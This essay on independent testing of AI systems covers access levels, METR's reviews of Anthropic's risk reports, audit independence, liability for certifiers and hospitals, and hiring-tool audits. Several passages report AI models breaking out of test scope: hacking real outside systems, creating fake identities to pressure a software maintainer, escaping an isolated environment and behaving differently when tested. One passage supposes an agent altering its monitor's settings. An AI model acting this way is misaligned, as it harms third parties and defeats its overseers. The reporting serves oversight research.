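A hospital that reviews its staff's conversations with an AI assistant sees little beyond the model's answers. The developer can also examine the model's internals, its training data, internal test results and logs of other customers' use. Even when an outsider designs a test well, their conclusions depend on how much of this the developer shares.

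### Four levels of access

Developers grant access in many combinations, but most fit one of four levels. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training.

| What the tester can see | A claim this can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through the public interface | On one day, the service answered 290 of 300 questions about drug interactions correctly | The underlying model has no dangerous abilities that its filters hide |
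| Answers with safeguards off, or the model's written reasoning | The model is able to carry out a certain cyberattack | An ordinary customer could get the model to do it |
| Weights and internals | A few hours of retraining make the model stop refusing harmful requests | The developer kept the test questions out of the training data |
| Training records, internal reports and usage data | The company's monitoring missed an incident in January | The monitoring will catch a kind of incident that has never happened |

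A tester with one level of access doesn't necessarily have the levels above it in the table. For example, an evaluator may read a company's internal reports without having access to the model's weights.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) is the best-known academic case for giving auditors more than the public interface. It argues that an auditor who sees only a model's answers has to guess which inputs will cause trouble. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, or retrain the model to bring out abilities it normally doesn't show. Information about how the developer built the model helps the auditor decide where to look.

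*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that testers need at least access to the public interface. Queries give concrete evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since this access can be necessary without being enough. But the second paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong a claim for current models. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". In later simulations of audits, described in the section on costs, more data or computing power sometimes made up for less access, though not for every task.

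Testing a model with its safeguards off can reveal behaviour that the released product might never show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and it was deliberately given internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, among other things, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI says its investigations have not found real-world harm.

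Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%. That range applies to a hacking exercise without safeguards, so it is almost no help in estimating how often a hospital's assistant would misbehave.

Records can reveal past events that no new query would reproduce. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced models, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Preparing for an outside review had exposed the gap before the reviewers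 read anything. The episode also shows why an outsider shouldn't take a company's clean search result as proof, since the first search had looked thorough too.

### What an adopter usually gets

A laboratory may negotiate deeper access under a confidentiality agreement. An adopter usually has the public interface and a contract, which may forbid attempts to bypass the safeguards or extract the model. A hospital that wants to test how easily a patient could trick its chatbot may therefore need permission.

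The developer can also change the model without notice while keeping its name. It may replace the weights, edit the hidden instructions, adjust the filters or send some requests to a different model. Some developers offer dated versions that stay fixed until they are retired, but the filters around them may still change. If the hospital gets the model through a software vendor, it may not know which model it is using.

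An adopter can watch for changes by repeatedly asking the model the same questions. Suppose a hospital runs 300 questions every month and the model usually gets 90% right. Chance alone could make two runs differ by about 5 percentage points, or somewhat less if the model answers each question consistently. The hospital would need about 6,900 questions to reduce that margin to 1 point. So a small hospital could detect a serious decline but not a slight one, and it would not learn from the result what the developer had changed. A contract that requires notice of changes would be more useful, if the hospital has enough bargaining power to get one.

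Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid much of this problem. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, where nobody can change it from outside. If a laboratory publishes the hash of the model it tested, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, the hospital can compute the hash of its own copy and confirm that it has the same version. It usually can't do this with a model it reaches through an interface. The hospital's instructions and data will still differ from the laboratory's.

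A hospital with the staff and hardware can inspect and retrain an open-weight model. But the developer usually keeps the training data private, and without it the hospital cannot tell whether a high score on a medical exam reflects skill or whether the model was trained on the questions.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Few outsiders have been able to compare what a developer tells the public with what it writes internally. METR did so in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's second risk report, published that August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report raises its rating of the risk of misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

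To support this rating, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone noticing. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic also expects its monitoring and other controls to prevent catastrophe in most of the cases it considers.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

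The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so the conclusion may not hold for Anthropic's next model. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

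The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A few examples can matter this much. Suppose a company reports that its monitor caught 95 of 100 staged incidents. If the five misses have nothing in common, the monitor is fairly good. If an AI agent changed the monitor's settings in all five, the monitor may be useless against that kind of action. The published figure would be accurate in both cases.

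Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. Readers can learn this from METR's review, but not how far off that view was. The lack of redactions in the review is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic had already removed the examples from its own public report.

Even the internal report was limited as evidence, because Anthropic chose what went into it. METR had gone further in a 2025 pilot review, in which it received redacted and unredacted drafts and then obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. Checking underlying material proved valuable when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that a summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with that report's conclusion about the risk from automated research, but only because of other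 evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Testers can learn more about a monitoring system by trying to defeat it. Bot Mutiny reports that, during a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this, and testers would need access again to check the fixes.

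### More access for the tester, less evidence for the public

METR got much deeper access for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

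The public cannot check most of the basis for this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed what it could not discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

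*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how wording can mislead without being false. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean a factor of 1.3. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

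In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic changed its terms for outside evaluators while METR was still working on these two assessments. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators'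 expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Tests are hard to repeat here because another team can't rerun an analysis if it isn't allowed to see the data.

### Secure environments for models and test data

Some conflicts over access are easier to solve because the tester needs a test result but doesn't need to see the model. For example, a hospital may refuse to send patient records to a developer, and the developer may refuse to send its model weights to the hospital. They can still run the test in a secure environment.

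In one common design, each side encrypts its model or records and sends them to a computer with an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's operator should not be able to read. The processor issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running in the enclave. Each side checks that this is the program they agreed on, then releases its decryption key to the enclave. The program runs the model on the records, and only the agreed results leave, such as the model's sensitivity and the number of false alarms. BeeKeeperAI's testing service offered this kind of protection.

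Both sides have to trust the processor's maker, and security researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves. The results can reveal private information too. If a model flags 40 patients in a group of 100, but only 39 when the tester leaves one patient out, the tester has learned that the model flagged that patient. The program therefore has to restrict which results leave the enclave, which limits what testers can investigate.

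Good testing often requires someone to look at the errors. When a sepsis model misses a case, a doctor may need to read the chart to see whether the patient really had sepsis. The hospital can do this with its own records, but an outside tester who sees only totals cannot. The attestation shows only which file ran in the test. Buyers who use the model through an interface have no independent way to check that the developer provides them with the same file.

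An enclave also would not have revealed what METR learned from the withheld examples. The examples concerned a company's monitoring of its own systems, and METR learned about them from a written report.

### What the EU Code asks of developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one of the few official documents that set detailed terms for outside evaluators' access. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The access terms apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

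A developer that signs the Code agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own tests. It must give them adequate access, information and time. Depending on the test, access can include the model's internals and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

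The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception is realistic, but it could apply often.

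Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators for their tests or findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service and giving the developer time before they publish.

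Much depends on how "adequate" is interpreted. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. A developer could interpret the Code just as flexibly unless the EU AI Office, which oversees these models, objects. The Code also does little for ordinary adopters, since a hospital that licenses an AI assistant does not become an evaluator under it.

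### Why developers restrict access

Security is the most easily justified reason for limiting access. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and every outside copy gives thieves another place to attack. Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026 they stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce this risk while still giving access by having evaluators work in the company's offices on its equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic.

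Tests can also harm third parties. The four incidents Anthropic found happened in tests built by an outside partner, which had told the model it had no internet access when it did. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic now plans tighter controls over such environments. But OpenAI disclosed that its own models escaped an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. These incidents are a reason for everyone who tests with safeguards off to isolate their tests better, but they give developers little reason to exclude outside testers in particular.

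Trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. The company said its redactions in the November study were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. Withholding such information serves the public interest if faster competition makes AI more dangerous. But it also protects the company's profits, and it could hide embarrassing facts that outsiders cannot tell apart from real secrets.

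In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. She works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. She gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, need evidence to join the debate about standards. And readers who see the evidence can tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

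She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and that METR itself did not publish its prompts or code from an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Her argument is more persuasive for monitoring failures, which competitors could use to fix the same weakness in their own systems, than for more efficient training methods, which would mostly help them build stronger models sooner. Redactions need not remove the most important evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

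The last reason is that some findings are dangerous to publish. A prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards could help someone build a weapon, and a description of what a monitor misses could help an attacker evade the monitor. Withholding such details is reasonable while the weakness exists. Software companies commonly publish the details of security flaws once they have released a fix. An AI developer could do the same, and in the meantime disclose how many failures it found and how serious they were. A hospital needs to know whether the version it uses is affected and when the developer expects to fix it, but it doesn't need the prompt that defeated the safeguards.

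## Who answers for a tested system that fails

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis model that an accredited laboratory has tested. The model gives a patient a score just below the alert threshold, the nurses attend to the patients with alerts, and a doctor recognises the sepsis twelve hours late, after which the patient dies. The family wants to know why, the hospital wants to prevent another death, and a court may have to decide who pays. People call all three "accountability", although a different organisation may be responsible for each.

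### Explaining, correcting and paying

An organisation can be accountable because it has to explain a decision, because it has the power to stop or correct the system, or because it is liable, meaning it may owe compensation for harm.

| | What it may have to explain | What it can stop or correct | When it might be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why the model gave this patient a low score | It can fix or withdraw the model | The model was defective or the sales claims were misleading |
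| Laboratory | Which patients and counting method it used | It can correct or withdraw its report | It tested carelessly and owed the patient a duty of care |
| Accreditor | Why it judged the laboratory competent | It can suspend the accreditation | Rarely, since it never examined the model |
| Hospital | Why it chose this model, threshold and staffing | It can change the threshold or switch the model off | It chose, used or monitored the model carelessly |

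Only the hospital and the developer can do much to prevent the next death. Even if the laboratory withdraws its report, the model keeps running at every hospital that has already bought it. The duty to explain also depends on who has a right to ask. A laboratory that works for the developer may owe an explanation to the developer alone, and the family might have to sue to see the laboratory's records.

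An adopter can assign some responsibilities before a system fails. Kim and colleagues' assurance framework includes a matrix of each party's responsibilities at every stage of a system's life, and interview questions to check whether people fulfilled them. A hospital could use such a matrix to record who reviews missed cases and who may switch the model off. The matrix would not decide liability, because a patient who never agreed to it can still sue anyone listed in it.

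### Whether an assessor is free to report bad news

Supporters of outside testing argue that it makes developers more accountable, because a developer is no longer the only judge of its own product. This is true only if the assessor can report bad results, outsiders can see what it tested and found, and somebody has to act on the findings.

Developers usually choose and pay their assessors, so a laboratory that fails too many products may lose clients. A developer can benefit from choosing its assessors even if every laboratory is honest. The sepsis model in the earlier example falls short of the required sensitivity but has about a 20% chance of passing a small test by luck. If the developer commissions five laboratories that each use different patients, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer can then publish a passing report and keep the others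 private.

Evaluators of frontier models have tried to write rules against conflicts of interest. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with such companies, and whose payment does not depend on their findings. Anthropic has a similar rule against evaluators holding equity in the company they assess. One of its chosen evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also partners with Anthropic to sell AI services to businesses. Whether Accenture would meet the letter's conditions depends on how much business counts as significant.

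Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's twelve member organisations are too close to the industry. He points to staff who have moved between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. The chief executive of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he examines the forum's detailed standard and finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators also face a pressure that no rule about money removes, because one who writes a harsh report may not get access next time.

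These are reasons to expect some softening, but they do not show how much occurs. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, the same month that Anthropic announced METR's team inside the company. Evaluators also differ in how much they depend on access. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would set the organisation back but not threaten its existence. A complete ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know how these systems work, while a waiting period after leaving a company and a bar on negotiating for a job during an evaluation would exclude far fewer.

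An honest assessor can still produce a misleading report if the developer sets a narrow scope. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. For example, a laboratory asked to test a sepsis model only in emergency departments could accurately report that the model works well there. A hospital might then use it in intensive care, where it works less well.

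Under the Illinois audit law, the attorney general can read the full report, but the public gets only a high-level summary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). This is a reasonable compromise if the attorney general's staff have the time and expertise to understand the report. Elsewhere, even regulators may not see the findings. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York State's frontier AI law, argues that confidentiality agreements between developers and assessors should never keep findings from regulators.

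### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex and race:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

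If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

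The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than an interview can decide that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool, has found a lawful reason not to publish, or is ignoring the law.

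Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided the law didn't apply to them and published nothing. CHAI's registry had the same problem, but this law was supposed to make publication compulsory.

The audits also omit some kinds of discrimination. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that advocates who asked why the law did not cover disability were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Measuring it is difficult because many applicants don't disclose a disability, but the omission means an employer can publish a clean audit of a tool that unfairly rejects disabled applicants.

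Enforcement was weak too. The city relied largely on complaints, and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The law therefore failed mainly because it covered too few systems and was poorly enforced, and requiring an independent auditor could not fix either problem. A similar law for hospitals would work better if it covered every model that scores patients for sepsis, no matter how much weight doctors said they gave the score. It would also need a regulator that checks compliance without waiting for complaints.

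### What a certifier owes to patients

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The company went bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system.

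Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but had not inspected its business records or ordered tests of the implants. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland maintained that its job was to assess the quality system and that PIP had deceived it.

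In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions under which these bodies must compensate patients to national law.

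National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017. In 2020 the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable for harm to patients, and sent another claim back to a lower court. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

A certifier that assesses an AI developer's documents is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland. If the developer invents its test results, the certifier may miss the fraud while doing everything its contract requires. The EU has since changed its medical device rules to require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. For a sepsis model, the equivalent would be to test the version that hospitals use, on records the developer has never seen.

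US law on testers is older and less settled. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried Good Housekeeping magazine's seal. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because it had endorsed the shoes to encourage people to buy them. A laboratory that lets a developer advertise its approval might face a similar claim. Such a claim would be harder to bring against a laboratory that only reported figures obtained by a stated method, particularly as the patient would probably never have seen the report.

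The case for making certifiers liable is that otherwise their main financial risk is losing clients, which encourages leniency. But a small laboratory could not afford insurance if it had to compensate every patient harmed by a model it tested, and only large firms might remain. It seems reasonable to hold laboratories liable only for careless testing within the stated scope. This would give them a reason to check their work without making them pay for every harm the model causes in hospitals.

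### Whether the adopter should answer

Supporters of local validation can counter that local testing makes the hospital more accountable. The hospital chooses the model, sets the threshold and decides how many nurses will answer the alerts. It can also see the harm and switch the model off. If it has to test the model too, it has the evidence it needs for these decisions and can't use a distant laboratory's certificate as an excuse.

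This argument is convincing for the decisions a hospital controls. But a hospital can't inspect the training data of a proprietary model, and a small hospital sees too few cases to test the model precisely. A small hospital may also have little chance of negotiating a contract with a vendor that supplies its whole record system. Making the hospital answer for everything would burden the party with the least information and bargaining power, and would give the developer less reason to fix the model.

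A better division makes each party responsible for what it controls. In the opening example, the hospital would be responsible if the score was low because its system sent the blood results late, and the developer would be if it had trained the model on billing codes that identify sepsis poorly. Finding the cause requires records from both, so a purchase contract should oblige each to keep its records and share them after an incident.

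Local testing can also create evidence against the hospital that does it. If the hospital measured a sensitivity of 62% and went ahead, the family's lawyer can ask why it accepted that figure. A hospital that never tested has no such document. It is not necessarily safer in court, though, because a judge may consider the failure to test careless in itself. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not rely on the fact that many others leave their models unchecked. (Courts have often given more weight to common practice in medicine, so this outcome is far from certain.)

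### What the law asks of adopters, and how courts divide liability

The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require adopters to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Adopters who control the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. The Act does not explicitly require a hospital to measure a model's accuracy on its own patients before using it.

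US duties are narrower. A 2024 federal rule required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. California went further in September 2026. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that the state's new laws place duties on the developers of AI tools used in hospitals and protect clinicians' right to use their own judgement when a hospital uses those tools. That right also makes it easier to blame a doctor for failing to overrule a tool such as a sepsis model.

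Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) examines 51 US decisions about physical injuries involving software. Patients had sued developers over defects in the software, hospitals over how they chose or maintained it, and doctors for following or ignoring its recommendations. Mello and Guha note that developers can use contracts to shift liability to hospitals. They advise hospitals to bargain over those terms, but this advice is much more useful to a large health system than to a rural clinic.

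Regulatory clearance does not necessarily protect a developer either. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker cleared through the same route as the Bayesian Health sepsis device, because that review mainly assesses equivalence to an older product, not safety. In 2008, the court gave much stronger protection to devices that had passed the FDA's full premarket approval. Patients may therefore find it harder to sue over a device that has passed a more thorough official test.

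In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, the developer of software that many employers use to screen candidates. In 2024, a federal court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

Legislators are closing some of the remaining gaps. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives this as the bill's purpose. The rule applies to both developers and users but doesn't divide the cost between them. A draft bill in the US House would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

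New EU product liability rules cover software in products sold from 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service can count as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own patients' data could therefore take on some of the developer's liability, which may discourage hospitals from fine-tuning models to fit their patients.

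### A clearinghouse to assign and pay assessors

One way to reduce conflicts of interest is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to audits. Auditors would have less reason to please developers, because developers could not decide who got the next job. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

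An experiment outside AI provides good evidence for this kind of reform. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers recheck some readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

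The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that random assignment alone would be enough. The rechecks probably mattered a great deal, and chimney smoke is easier to recheck than a general-purpose model, where two competent teams may disagree about what to measure. A sepsis model is closer to chimney smoke in this respect, because a second laboratory could run the same version on the same records and should get almost the same figures.

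The clearinghouse also has weaknesses. Because the scheme is optional, developers who expect a bad result can stay out, as they could with CHAI's laboratories. If only three organisations can test for biological weapons risks, the clearinghouse has little choice in which to assign, and developers will soon know all three. A clearinghouse that decides who may audit whom would also be exposed to the same partisan influence as federal agencies. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have increased that influence, and treats this as a reason to rely on private auditors under federal oversight.

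According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the AI developer Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 that included government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they would not depend on any one developer.

### When approval brings legal protection

Some states want to use independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that a government licenses or designates. If verification is voluntary, developers need a reason to submit their products. Legal protection is one of the strongest reasons a state can offer, but it could also do serious damage. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective, and warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

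California's SB 813 offered developers less legal protection as it was amended. The first version offered civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May 2025, certification gave the developer only a presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The text that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Ohio's HB 628 would still create a presumption against liability for developers and adopters of verified systems, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission.

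| Proposal or law | What the family in the sepsis case would face |
|---|---|
| California, March 2025 version | No civil claim over the certified model |
| California, May 2025 version | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the family could try to rebut |
| Ohio HB 628 | A presumption against liability, which the family could try to rebut |
| California, law signed in 2026 | An ordinary lawsuit in which the audit counts as evidence |

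A family that sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. With a presumption in place, it would also have to overcome an official approval, probably before seeing the developer's internal records. The developer would also have a strong incentive to look for the most lenient assessor. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* urged lawmakers not to settle too early who certifies that a company is making a good-faith effort. If a state does offer protection, it should cover only the tested version and use, and only harms that the assessor examined. For example, a test on adults in emergency departments should not help a developer defend itself over a death in intensive care.

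California's final law avoids most of this danger but gives developers little reason to take part. Nobody has to hire a verification organisation. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organisations, which must cover expertise and independence. Developers can still choose and pay their assessors, at market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report yearly on its methods and on changes in its funding, and explain any redactions.

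A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expects separate state rules to conflict with national and international standards that are still developing. Such conflicts would be costly for developers who sell in many markets, although the law directs the state to align its criteria with existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable.

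Both California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The family in the sepsis case would therefore still need other evidence to show whether the model should have caught the patient's illness.

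## Ways of dividing the work between laboratories and adopters

A shared laboratory can compare products across many sites, while a hospital knows its own patients and staff. Several arrangements try to combine these strengths. They differ in which checks happen once for all adopters, which each adopter repeats, who holds the results and what triggers a retest.

### How medical laboratories split the work

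Hospitals have divided the work of checking blood tests this way for decades. The manufacturer of a potassium test establishes how well it performs, and the FDA clears it. Each medical laboratory that buys the test must then check it on site before reporting any patient's result. *Verification of Performance Specifications*, a brochure from CMS, the federal agency that administers the rules, traces them to a 1988 law meant to make results reliable "regardless of where or by whom the test was performed".

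According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy (how close results are to the true value), precision (how closely repeated results agree) and reportable range (the lowest to highest values it may report). It must also confirm that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. A laboratory that modifies the test can't rely on the manufacturer's figures and must establish the test's performance itself, including the smallest amount the test can detect and which substances interfere with it.

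After that, the laboratory usually runs at least two control samples of known concentration on each day that it tests patients, and it can't report patients' results if the controls fail. It verifies the calibration at least every six months, and sooner if it replaces a critical part, changes reagents or sees an unusual trend in the controls. It records all this work.

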